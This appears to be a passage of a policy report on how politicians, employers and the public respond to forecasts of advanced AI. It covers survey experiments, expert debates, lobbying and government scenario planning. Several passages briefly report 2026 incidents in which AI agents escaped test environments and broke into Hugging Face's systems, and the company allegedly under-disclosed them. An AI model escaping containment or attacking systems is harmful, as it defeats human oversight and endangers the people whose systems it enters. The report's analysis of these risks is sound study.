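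Higher ratings may not lead to action either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction warnings have failed to produce sustained public mobilisation, and that people respond more to messages about jobs, relationships and mental health. Their evidence includes their own tests of messages on the public. Several of them work for organisations that campaign on AI, which gives them practical experience but also a stake in the answer.

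### Dates for transformative AI

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether advanced AI worries people more when it seems closer. In March 2024, they randomly told 2,440 American adults that transformative AI would cause job losses by 2026, by 2030 or by 2060, or gave them no such message (fieldwork date from ScienceBlog, *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*). The earlier dates generally raised neither concern about job losses nor support for universal basic income, limits on automation or retraining (UC Merced, *Future Shock or Future Shrug*, 2025). Taken together, the three groups given a date were more concerned about unemployment than the control group, but they wanted the same policies.

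According to ScienceBlog, most participants didn't change their minds about when automation would affect them. If people told "2026" didn't believe it, the experiment can't show whether believing it would have changed what they wanted, so it doesn't establish that people's timelines have no effect on their politics. The reminder about 2100 had no significant effect on local officials either. A sentence or two about dates may be too weak to influence anyone, whether voters or local officials.

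### German tax advisers

Researchers in Germany changed employers' beliefs about automation. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, surveyed tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025, using the email addresses of everyone in the profession's official register. The final sample had 1,736 respondents, about 2% of the more than 80,000 addresses. Three-quarters were self-employed, and the median firm had nine employees.

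Respondents first estimated how much of the core work in four occupations could already be done by software. They then saw a chart of their own estimates. For three randomly chosen groups, the chart also showed figures from a research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency for some or all of the occupations. A control group saw only its own estimates. All respondents then gave a new estimate on a separate screen.

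| Occupation | Core tasks that software could do, according to the institute | Respondents whose first estimate was lower |
|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% | 99.3% |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% | 93.9% |
| Tax adviser | 62% | 97.7% |
| Auditor | 57% | 89.1% |

People who saw the institute's figures raised their estimates, while the control group barely changed theirs. The revisions were largest for clerks and assistants and smaller for tax advisers and auditors. Since 98% of respondents were tax advisers, they were more willing to accept that software could do their employees' work than their own. They may have been protecting their self-image, or they may have known more about their own job than the institute did.

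The new beliefs did not change short-term plans for hiring or dismissals. Brüll and colleagues also linked the answers to data from Germany's largest aggregator of job advertisements and found no change in the vacancies respondents posted. Respondents who had seen the figures expected higher revenue and profits, with very little of the gain going to wages. Germany largely fixes the prices of tax services, so the researchers infer that firms expected each clerk to serve more clients. These respondents also reported more plans to train staff and adopt AI.

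Respondents also changed their profit forecasts, which makes it less likely that they merely copied the number on the chart. However, they may have felt some pressure to sound optimistic about software after reading that it can do a clerk's job. The evidence on vacancies is more convincing because the firms did not know that their job advertisements would be used to measure their response.

An employer can therefore come to believe that software could do all of a clerk's core tasks and still keep the clerk. This is understandable, because the institute counts what existing technology could do in principle, gives every task equal weight, and does not predict that clerks will lose their jobs. Qualified clerks had also been hard to find in this industry for years. The chart was not about AGI, so the experiment can't show how a firm would respond if its owner came to expect machines that could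 also do her own work.

*GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (2025) reports a smaller experiment with 130 mid-level managers at a large consulting firm. The managers were randomly split between two classrooms and judged slide decks that junior analysts had made with or without a GPT model. Only the managers in one classroom knew how the analysts had produced each deck. This design can show how disclosure affects managers' views of AI-assisted work, but not how they view more capable systems.

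### A public talk at Harvard

Changing people's minds about catastrophe might take much longer than the minute needed to read a chart. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for another 35 minutes, and the audience also asked questions.

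About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. Their average estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

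Kestin and Soares write that the event "produced" the increases. That is plausible, but they had no control group, and people may answer differently the second time they see a question, especially with the speaker still in the room. Those who left early may have been the least convinced. The audience's answers were also unusual before the event; AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Even in this willing audience, 61% gave the same answer before and after.

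### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and the concerned

A much longer exchange changed people's views even less. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about it. The concerned participants were specialists suggested by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement, in which many people work on AI risk. Over eight weeks, both groups read, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

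The table gives median answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being because of AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
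| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The concerned group accounted for nearly all the change in percentage points, although each group's estimate changed by a fifth of its starting value. The concerned group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end.

The discussion may not have caused even this small convergence. The institute describes no control group that made the same forecasts without talking to the other side, and many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments they had heard. The organisers chose both groups for their strong views, and people with extreme answers often give slightly milder ones when asked again.

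The two sides still disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in every domain, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps, while the concerned participants started from the record of large mammals that died out after humans arrived. Both sides could summarise each other's arguments well and thought advanced AI very likely this century, so neither misunderstanding nor disbelief in advanced AI explains the remaining gap.

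Much of the project was a search for cruxes, short-term questions whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were poor cruxes. For both groups, a highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds, which suggests that some of these beliefs depend on what people's peers believe.

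An earlier, larger exercise ended the same way. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, asked specialists and superforecasters to persuade each other over four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views. Participants in adversarial collaborations on other subjects report more movement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not and 41% called it complicated. But those scholars could often test their disagreement with a joint study, which is not possible for disagreements about the year 2100.

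### Demonstrations and decisions

The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would persuade them more than theory. The 2026 escapes from OpenAI's test environments are closer to such evidence than anything available in 2023, although leaving a sandbox is not the same as copying oneself and avoiding shutdown. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether they changed their minds.

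None of these experiments tests whether a live demonstration of AI changes what a director or civil servant believes about AGI, whether the change lasts for months, or whether it alters a budget. The Schiffs reached real legislators but measured clicks rather than beliefs. Brüll and colleagues tracked employers' job advertisements, but told the employers only about existing technology. The experiments on extinction and transformative AI recruited members of the public rather than directors or civil servants.

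In a direct test, researchers would randomly choose which company boards watch an AI agent work through a long task, then check a year later which boards had paid for a contingency plan. If one board in ten would have paid for a plan anyway and the demonstration doubled that share, the test would need about 400 boards for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

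## Reasons given for dismissing or engaging with advanced AI

Surveys and experiments leave little room for people's own reasons, because researchers write the questions and usually the possible answers too. People explain their reasons more fully in interviews, meetings with lobbyists and published arguments. These sources can show that somebody holds an objection and how they put it, but not how many others share it. Stated reasons can also mislead. For example, a minister who calls AGI too vague to plan for may actually lack the budget to plan for it.

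### Briefings of UK parliamentarians

Some of the most detailed first-hand accounts of how politicians respond come from García Martínez, a campaigner who briefed lawmakers for ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. She described these meetings in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). Her later account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, covers 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126 of them, and only staff attended the other 14. About 42% of the sample sat in the House of Commons, 35% in the House of Lords, and 22% in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures.

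ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament and approached politicians who had never heard of it. Those who agreed to a 45-minute meeting on the dangers of AI were probably more open to the subject than those who ignored the emails. García Martínez wrote for other campaigners, so she pairs most of the objections she reports with a reply she found useful. Because parliamentarians are usually too polite to tell a visitor that she has wasted their time, she judges a meeting by what they do afterwards, such as introducing her to a colleague or publicly supporting the campaign.

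By May 2025, one in three of the parliamentarians she had met supported ControlAI's statement. It cites a warning about extinction from scientists and the heads of AI companies, claims that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Early on, staff and MPs had all predicted that "nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed. Some got involved through colleagues without ever meeting ControlAI, so the total doesn't show how many of the 140 briefings succeeded. Signing also doesn't amount to supporting a ban, since the statement calls for regulation. ControlAI argued for prohibition more directly in later conversations.

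García Martínez expected Labour and Conservative politicians to react differently, but found that party mattered less than whether someone had studied computer science, worked on problems such as climate change or had a child in the technology industry. American local officials did divide along party lines over AI policy. However, they were choosing among specific measures, while ControlAI presented one broad statement to people who had already agreed to meet.

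An interviewer who isn't campaigning on the issue could check these accounts by asking a random sample of parliamentarians the same open questions. Vael Gates did something similar with AI researchers, holding structured interviews with around 100 experts about their views on risk, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). For officials, the closest equivalent is the written answers from American security practitioners, who also described colleagues who had yet to take AGI seriously.

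### The meaning of "AGI"

Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, an article for the website Tech Policy Press, complains that AGI is hard to plan for because nobody can tell whether it has happened. His example is a conversation between the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI. They first described AGI as a system that could do almost anything a person does at a computer, only better. They then weakened this to "extraordinarily capable A.I. systems", and finally to systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio points out that a calculator or an automatic telephone switchboard could meet the last definition.

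Company leaders disagree just as widely about what counts as AGI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has described it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has suggested the standard should be a system that can turn $100,000 into $1 million. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly defines AGI by profit, according to Salvaggio's *AGI Hype*, an online essay on how the industry gains from policymakers' interest in existential risk. Salvaggio argues that such a loose goal lets a company present almost any new model as a step towards AGI.

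This objection is fair when a strategy paper promises to prepare for "AGI by 2030" without defining it, but it is a poor objection to planning itself, because planners can name the capability that matters to them. An insurer can ask what happens if software settles nine in ten claims without staff, and never use the term AGI. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) reports that some American policymakers are interested in standardising the definition and in learning how likely and how large the risks are. However, the difference between the LEAP panel's answers and those of the security practitioners suggests that a strict definition can move the expected date by decades.

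### Claims from companies that stand to gain

Some of the parliamentarians whom García Martínez briefed argued that AI companies' predictions deserve the same suspicion as any other sales forecast, because investment in these companies depends heavily on the promise of AGI. She calls this a fair concern but answers that many of the warnings come from people with no such interest. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI, left Google to speak about the risks. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, has also warned about them, and some former employees of AI companies were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak publicly.

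It is also unclear whether frightening people is good for business. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked 24 experienced researchers to assess the state of their field. Their report, AAAI (2025), describes the suspicion that companies emphasise extreme outcomes to make their work look important and to distract from harms they already cause. It adds that one can reasonably wonder whether a company benefits from a story in which its technology ends humanity.

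The incidents of 2026 partly test the claim that AI companies exaggerate the danger to attract investors. A company doing that would want publicity for its agents' escapes, but California alleges that OpenAI disclosed only a minority of the incidents in which it lost control of agents. If that is right, OpenAI played down the danger, at least in the cases it did not disclose.

Self-interest is therefore a reason to look for other evidence, and to discount a promise of AGI within three years more heavily than an admission against the speaker's own interests. ControlAI's statement cites the chief executives as authorities on extinction, but anyone who thinks they are too self-interested to be believed about AGI's arrival has little reason to be persuaded by their signatures.

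### The AAAI survey and Tech Policy Press

Salvaggio's main evidence that AGI is not close is a survey of 475 people that AAAI carried out for its March 2025 report. Two-thirds of respondents worked mainly in universities, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. The table combines figures that Salvaggio quotes with others from The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

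| Opinion | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Scaling up current AI approaches is unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI | 76% |
| Designing AI with acceptable risks and benefits should take priority over pursuing AGI directly | 77% |
| Research should not pause until safety mechanisms are in place | 70% |
| The public should control any AGI that private companies develop | 82% |

The 76% is probably a share of fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body. AAAI warns about self-selection in the robotics chapter.

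The respondents were judging whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would lead to AGI, not when AGI would arrive. An engineer in 1900 who doubted that bigger balloons would lead to aeroplanes would have been right, even though the first powered flight was three years away. Similarly, one AI researcher who doubted scaling may have expected a better method within five years, and another within a century. "Unlikely" also covers a wide range of probabilities. A researcher who puts the chance at 25% could reasonably choose it, and few planners would ignore a 25% chance of AGI.

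Surveys that ask for dates give better support to Salvaggio's title. The median dates given by AI researchers in 2023 and LEAP's experts in 2026 were both around the middle of the century.

Systems have improved considerably since the AAAI survey. According to The Decoder, the AAAI researchers identified long-term planning as one weakness, but METR's measurements and the coordinated break-in at Hugging Face both suggest that models have since become much better at long tasks. Over 60% of respondents to the survey's questions on reasoning thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. That estimate will look doubtful if mathematicians accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic model reportedly produced, unless the model relied heavily on symbolic techniques.

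These results don't settle AAAI's question, because developers have changed their training methods as well as the size of their models. A respondent who doubted scaling in early 2025 can credit much of the progress to new methods. But an official who used the 76% to dismiss AGI in 2026 would be relying on answers from early 2025 that were only about scaling.

Salvaggio also suggests that policymakers act as though AGI were near because they face hard problems with no quick solutions and crave the answer that technology companies are selling. They may also want a great transformation to happen under their leadership. The article's photograph shows President Trump announcing Stargate, a huge data-centre project, with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. But a president can back data centres for the investment and construction jobs, whether or not he expects AGI soon. Politicians can also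 prepare for AGI without thinking it likely, just as a city can build flood defences without expecting a flood next year.

### Slow adoption

In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that became one of the best-known arguments against planning around superintelligence. They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They expect AI's effects to unfold over decades, and they think existing institutions can keep people in control of it.

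Their argument separates what a model can do from what people do with it. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides with the same title, gives an example for each stage:

- Invention produces a capability, such as a large language model.
- Innovation turns it into a product, such as an editor that helps programmers write code.
- Early adoption begins when individuals use the product to make simple apps.
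- Adaptation comes when people reorganise what they do around it, for instance with software made for a single user.

Each stage takes time, and a breakthrough in the first doesn't remove the delays in the others. An insurer that buys an excellent model for reading claims still has to connect it to old databases, satisfy the regulator and decide who is liable for mistakes. The central banks' surveys of executives fit this account well so far, as does the slow spread of electricity through American factories.

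People often adopt the "AI as normal technology" thesis for the wrong reason. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, interest in the essay that proposed it surged, apparently because the model had disappointed many people. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call this strange and tell readers persuaded by the disappointment that they may not understand the thesis. It concerns how fast society changes, so one weak model doesn't confirm it, nor, by the same logic, do the stronger models of 2026 refute it. They also admit that their view and the opposing one can each seem almost tautological to their own supporters. That makes either view hard to test with a single event.

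*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the essay may appeal to readers partly because they want it to be true, and its author admits to wanting the same. That would explain the essay's popularity without showing that it is wrong. A more serious problem is that some dangers don't depend on adoption. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems during a test, before any insurer had adopted them. Slow adoption gives a labour ministry more time to prepare, but it doesn't protect anyone from a laboratory accident.

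The argument would also fail if AI removed the delays itself. Agents might connect the databases and draft the regulatory filings, or new firms might displace the slow ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's supporters can answer that regulators, courts and customers would still set the pace. The dispute probably depends mainly on whether capable AI can get around slow organisations.

The phrase "AI as normal technology" has spread to business and policy audiences. The technology publisher O'Reilly ran an enthusiastic endorsement of the essay, contrasting it with the belief that AGI is just around the corner, which had shaped investment and government policy. A course page from Aalborg University tells business students that if AI is normal, Denmark can rely more on adapting its existing rules, but if AI is exceptional, Denmark may need new institutions. Legislators could misread the essay's title as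 a reason to leave AI alone. A review on the legal website Jotwell expects the title to become a catchphrase, and points out that the essay's argument doesn't extend to laws on current harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

### Terms of office and the feeling of helplessness

Politicians have little incentive to spend time on problems that may arrive after they leave office. An MP who gets a bus route restored can campaign on it at the next election. García Martínez writes that superintelligence can feel overwhelming and distant compared with a constituent who cannot get to work. British MPs also have few staff, typically three to five people, many of whom mainly handle constituency work. Some members of the Lords have no staff.

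Executives face similar pressure, and a chief executive who plans mainly for the coming year may reasonably leave AGI to her successor. But long commitments outlast the people who make them, so her successor may have fewer options. Whether AGI lies beyond the planning period depends on which forecast one accepts. A British MP elected in July 2024 must face the voters again by August 2029, three years before the security practitioners' median date for AGI but two decades before LEAP's. Members of the House of Lords don't stand for election, so comparing their support for the campaign with that of MPs would show how much elections matter.

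Other people accept that the problem is serious but conclude that they can do nothing about it. One parliamentarian interrupted a ControlAI briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Another objection was that governments had failed even to remove videos of suicides from the internet, so they could hardly manage something as powerful as advanced AI. García Martínez replies that this failure is a reason to act earlier, before companies release a technology that nobody can withdraw.

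A commenter on *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that researchers cannot study AGI because it doesn't exist. The commenter adds that legislators don't know what kind of technology they would have to regulate, so they could only ban AI research in general. In the commenter's view, such a ban would be harmful because current AI poses no existential danger.

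In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal reply that developers are already trying to build AGI and expect to succeed within two to five years. If the public doesn't influence that work now, it may lose the chance. This is a reason to act early, but it doesn't show which action would help. One option more modest than a general ban is to protect employees who report dangerous tests, which would require no knowledge of how a future AGI will work. An American campaigner quoted by García Martínez met at least five congressional offices in December 2024 that didn't know existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. Researchers can also now examine agents that left their test environments, which weakens the claim that they have nothing to study.

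Some people expect someone else to act. "That is what boards are for!" one parliamentarian told ControlAI, assuming directors would stop any system posing an unacceptable risk. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 show that companies will sometimes stop, but both came only after incidents with its agents.

### Attention to present harms

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, argues that talk of AGI helps the companies it is supposed to restrain. *The AGI Mythology*, published by the institute, claims that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry's development. The argument assumes that a warning about very powerful AI also advertises it, since an investor or general who hears that a system could overpower humanity may want to own one.

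The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this paper?* (2024) similarly claims that the myth of an all-powerful AGI takes money and attention from the immediate risks of particular applications. It also expects fear of AGI to lead to excessive regulation and central control of the digital economy. AI Now fears that AGI warnings will strengthen the AI industry, while the Internet Governance Project fears that they will stifle innovation and competition. The warnings are unlikely to have both effects on the same companies, but they might help large developers and hurt smaller ones.

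Salvaggio adds that leaders may postpone decisions because they hope AGI will make those decisions unnecessary. His example is people who accept rising energy use now because they expect AGI to solve climate change later. This is one of his better points because it depends only on leaders having an excuse for delay, not on existential and immediate risks competing with each other.

The experiments on headlines found little sign that the public was distracted, and one American meeting suggests that legislators can also discuss both kinds of harm. On 16 April 2026, a House subcommittee held a roundtable on AI's potential, and the discussion turned to existential concerns, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026). James Walkinshaw worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, William Timmons asked about pornographic images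 of real people, and John McGuire feared that a model might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces take lethal action.

Concern about present harms can also lead people to engage with advanced AI. García Martínez reports that sexualised deepfakes led some parliamentarians to doubt existing law and to seek a deeper understanding of AI. This may be why they attended a briefing about superintelligence. The AAAI report's chapter on ethics and safety calls the division between ethics researchers and safety researchers an "artificial schism", and about 56% of respondents wanted the two groups to coordinate more.

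### Trends and personal experience

People who plan for advanced AI often start from how fast AI is improving. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every few months, systems that seem far off today could arrive within the time it takes to build a power station. This argument assumes that the trend will continue and that the measured tasks resemble the work that matters. Narayanan disputes the second assumption because tests of models don't show whether products are useful. Salvaggio objects that vaguer claims, such as AI becoming "10x better every six to nine months", have no clear statistical meaning. METR's measurements of task length are more specific, but they cover mostly software tasks, so they are more informative for employers of programmers than for care homes.

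Using AI tools persuades some people to take AI seriously and leads others to dismiss it. García Martínez estimates that 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, and that they mainly used tools such as ChatGPT for occasional simple tasks. A staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" People who had asked it for a speech in their own style were often surprised by how good it was. She also jokes that a demonstration, such as a robot doing a backflip, conveys more than a polished presentation.

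Personal use of AI may explain people's attitudes toward it, but it is a weak guide to what advanced AI can do, whether the experience impresses or disappoints. It shows what one public product can do with one request, not what developers' unreleased models can do. Getting a bad recipe doesn't rule out that an agent could break into a computer system, and a fluent speech is weak evidence that AI can run a ministry.

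Some legislators heard about AI agents' actions without seeking a briefing. After the Hugging Face incident, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and the company's response. Senator Bernie Sanders was reportedly planning a bill to ban the development of superintelligence (IAPP, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

### Lead times and large stakes

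Laws, power stations and trained inspectors take years to produce. TIME published the case for starting early, noting that nobody knows when AGI will come. Senator Richard Blumenthal called the timing "the 64 billion dollar question". A government that needs five years to build a testing agency and might have only three will be late if it waits for certainty. But if legislators act early, they may write rules for a kind of system that developers have abandoned by the time the law takes effect. Long lead times therefore favour measures that would still be useful if the forecast were wrong, such as hiring technical staff.

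A large possible loss can justify preparation even at a modest probability, which is why households insure against fire. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and argues that states have an obligation under international law to regulate AI. It quotes António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, who spoke of an "existential threat" from runaway development without guardrails.

A tiny, invented probability can justify almost any policy if the supposed loss is large enough. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises this concern from a philosophical perspective. It notes that existential risk has influenced an international summit and a California bill, and argues that such interest needs a correspondingly strong argument. It then disputes recent versions of one of the two leading arguments, the claim that capable AI systems will tend to seek power. The usual reasoning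 is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off. The AAAI report's ethics and safety chapter gives this reasoning to explain why some researchers worry about advanced AI.

If the paper's criticism is correct, officials should lower their estimate of the danger from AI that pursues its own goals. They need not change their estimates of the risk of mass unemployment or AI-assisted cyberattacks, since neither depends on AI seeking power. An inexpensive precaution may still be justified even if danger from power-seeking AI is much less likely, but a worldwide ban needs much stronger support.

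### Expert warnings and fear of rivals

García Martínez found that when she told parliamentarians herself that AI could cause extinction, they asked her to prove it. She had better results when she showed them the 2023 statement by scientists and company heads and let them read the names. Some remarked, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." Relying on the signatories makes sense for politicians who can't assess neural networks themselves, and *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) suggests that most political leaders can't. But the list shows only that the signatories are worried. It leaves out those who declined to sign, and it doesn't show how likely extinction is.

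Experts are also a selected group. Salvaggio argues that students rarely prepare for a career in building AGI unless they believe it is possible and desirable, so the field fills with people who hold those beliefs. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. They may be less concerned because they haven't read the arguments, or they may have skipped the arguments because they found the subject implausible. The finding doesn't show which explanation is right, and both could be partly true. Officials should probably consult experts who disagree and ask each of them what evidence would change their mind.

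Fear of rivals can make people take AGI seriously without making them cautious. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic met members of a House committee to discuss advanced cyber models. Representative Andrew Garbarino said afterwards that partnerships with industry would help protect American AI development as China seeks an advantage, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military lead, a government has a reason to build it first, but also a reason to negotiate limits, because a rival that loses control of its AI could endanger everyone. Two officials with the same forecast can therefore want opposite policies, depending on whether they think a rival would keep an agreement and whether anyone could verify compliance.

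### Who brings the arguments to officials

AI companies know the most about unreleased models and have a large financial interest in how they describe them to officials. They also have money to spend on political influence. According to figures quoted by García Martínez, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI employed 299 federal lobbyists in the United States in 2024, including 18 at OpenAI. Many of them presumably worked on tax, competition and other subjects, so the total overstates lobbying on AI. She also cites plans by Silicon Valley companies and investors to put up to $200 million into two political funds for the 2026 elections, targeting politicians they considered insufficiently supportive of AI.

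Campaign groups have urged legislators to restrict AI. In a January 2024 briefing for the House of Representatives, the Center for AI Policy recommended extra rules for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power (*January 2024 House Briefing on Navigating AI's Future*, 2024). In its *2025 Impact report*, ControlAI says it briefed more than 200 parliamentarians in little over a year, and claims credit for two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. It also says it has helped US citizens send over 195,000 messages asking elected officials to support a prohibition. These are ControlAI's own figures, and parliamentarians may have had other reasons for holding the debates and hearings.

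The main criticism of these groups is that a few wealthy donors and convinced organisations can make a disputed danger look like settled expert opinion. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* notes that the Future of Life Institute alone received more than $600 million. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, compares attending an AGI-risk conference to attending a church service for someone else's faith. He found the participants friendly and their belief in imagined threats unshakable. Officials who hear mainly from people like this may never hear from a strong opponent of that belief.

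García Martínez argues in her defence that officials already hear from the other side. Several MPs and their staff told her that technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that they were glad to hear from someone about the risks. ControlAI also tells politicians what it wants, so they can discount its claims accordingly. Sceptics are invited too, such as Omaar (2023) of the technology think tank ITIF, whose statement at the Senate's December 2023 forum on "doomsday scenarios" addressed fears of "god-like AI".

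Funded fellowships raise a harder problem. A foundation pays a specialist to work temporarily in a legislator's office or a government agency. Unlike a lobbyist, who leaves when the meeting ends, a fellow may draft the questions for a hearing, and the people she advises may not know who paid her or how the foundation selected her. Defenders can reply that small offices would otherwise have no technical help, that fellows answer to the politician who supervises them, and that without sponsors, most specialists would come from industry. Publishing the funder and the selection criteria would answer much of the criticism. Offices can also hire scientists whose careers began elsewhere. In *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress*, Wagstaff (2025) spoke about advising Congress after two decades at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where she worked on machine learning for space exploration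 and on operating a Mars rover.

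## Government scenarios and simulation exercises

Officials can act without first settling whether AI threatens extinction, as some campaigners warn, or is a normal technology, as some computer scientists argue. They can check whether their department's plans would hold up in either future. Several governments have started to do this in an organised way by writing sets of AI scenarios and having officials play through some of them.

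### How officials build a set of scenarios

Scenario work starts with a list of important uncertainties that nobody can yet resolve, such as the pace of AI progress. The list leaves out what statisticians already know fairly well, such as the number of sixty-year-olds in 2030, even if it matters to a labour ministry. In 2023 the UK's Government Office for Science chose five uncertainties with the help of more than 70 experts: how capable AI would be, who would have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how countries would deal with one another. For each, officials described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030.

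The next step is to combine the outcomes. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 possible futures, too many for a department to read about. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains how officials compared every outcome with every other and removed implausible or incoherent combinations, a procedure called morphological analysis. This left 13, and experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used the same procedure for the five scenarios for policymakers in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025).

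The experts voted for variety, so the final five scenarios aren't the five most likely futures, and it would be a mistake to give each a one-in-five chance.

Officials then test a plan against each scenario. They ask where it fails, who gains or loses, and which actions would help in several futures. They can also start from a future they would like and work backwards to the present (backcasting), or add a sudden shock to a scenario. The British scenarios leave out any new action by the UK government. If a scenario already included a successful retraining scheme, a ministry could not use that scenario to find out whether it needed one.

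The last step is to name signs that would show which future is arriving. Sarma and colleagues at RAND suggest that a government should revise plans that depend on slow progress if AI can finish a software project lasting several weeks on its own, or if it automates more than half of AI research. They also suggest that departments watch for different signs, since safety measures should follow what AI can do, while a jobs programme can respond to measured layoffs and productivity.

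Outsiders can see the first sign fairly easily, but the second is harder to see because only the developers know how much of their research AI does. Sarma and colleagues expect competing laboratories to be reluctant to publish that figure. A sign is also of little use unless someone has decided in advance how to respond to it, and the American security practitioners knew of no such plan for loss of control.

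### Choosing between plans: an invented example

Suppose a labour ministry has three options for the next five years. It can plan only for slow AI progress and spend everything on ordinary retraining. It can keep its options open by also building a payment system that could deliver emergency income support within weeks. Or it can plan only for fast progress and start paying generous income support now. Its officials score each option from 0 to 10 in three futures. All the numbers are invented.

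| Option | Slow progress | Medium progress | Fast progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only for slow progress | 10 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Keep options open | 8 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Commit fully | 2 | 7 | 10 | 8 |

An option's regret in a given future is how far its score falls below the best score any option gets in that future. Under fast progress, a ministry that planned only for slow progress scores 0 when it could have scored 10, so its regret is 10. Full commitment does worst under slow progress, where it scores 2 instead of 10, a regret of 8. Keeping options open has a regret of at most 4, so a minister who wants to limit her worst regret would pick it.

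She might choose differently if she had probabilities. Suppose only slow and fast progress are possible, and call the chance of fast progress *p*. The expected scores are:

- plan only for slow progress: 10(1 − *p*)
- keep options open: 8(1 − *p*) + 6*p* = 8 − 2*p*
- commit fully: 2(1 − *p*) + 10*p* = 2 + 8*p*

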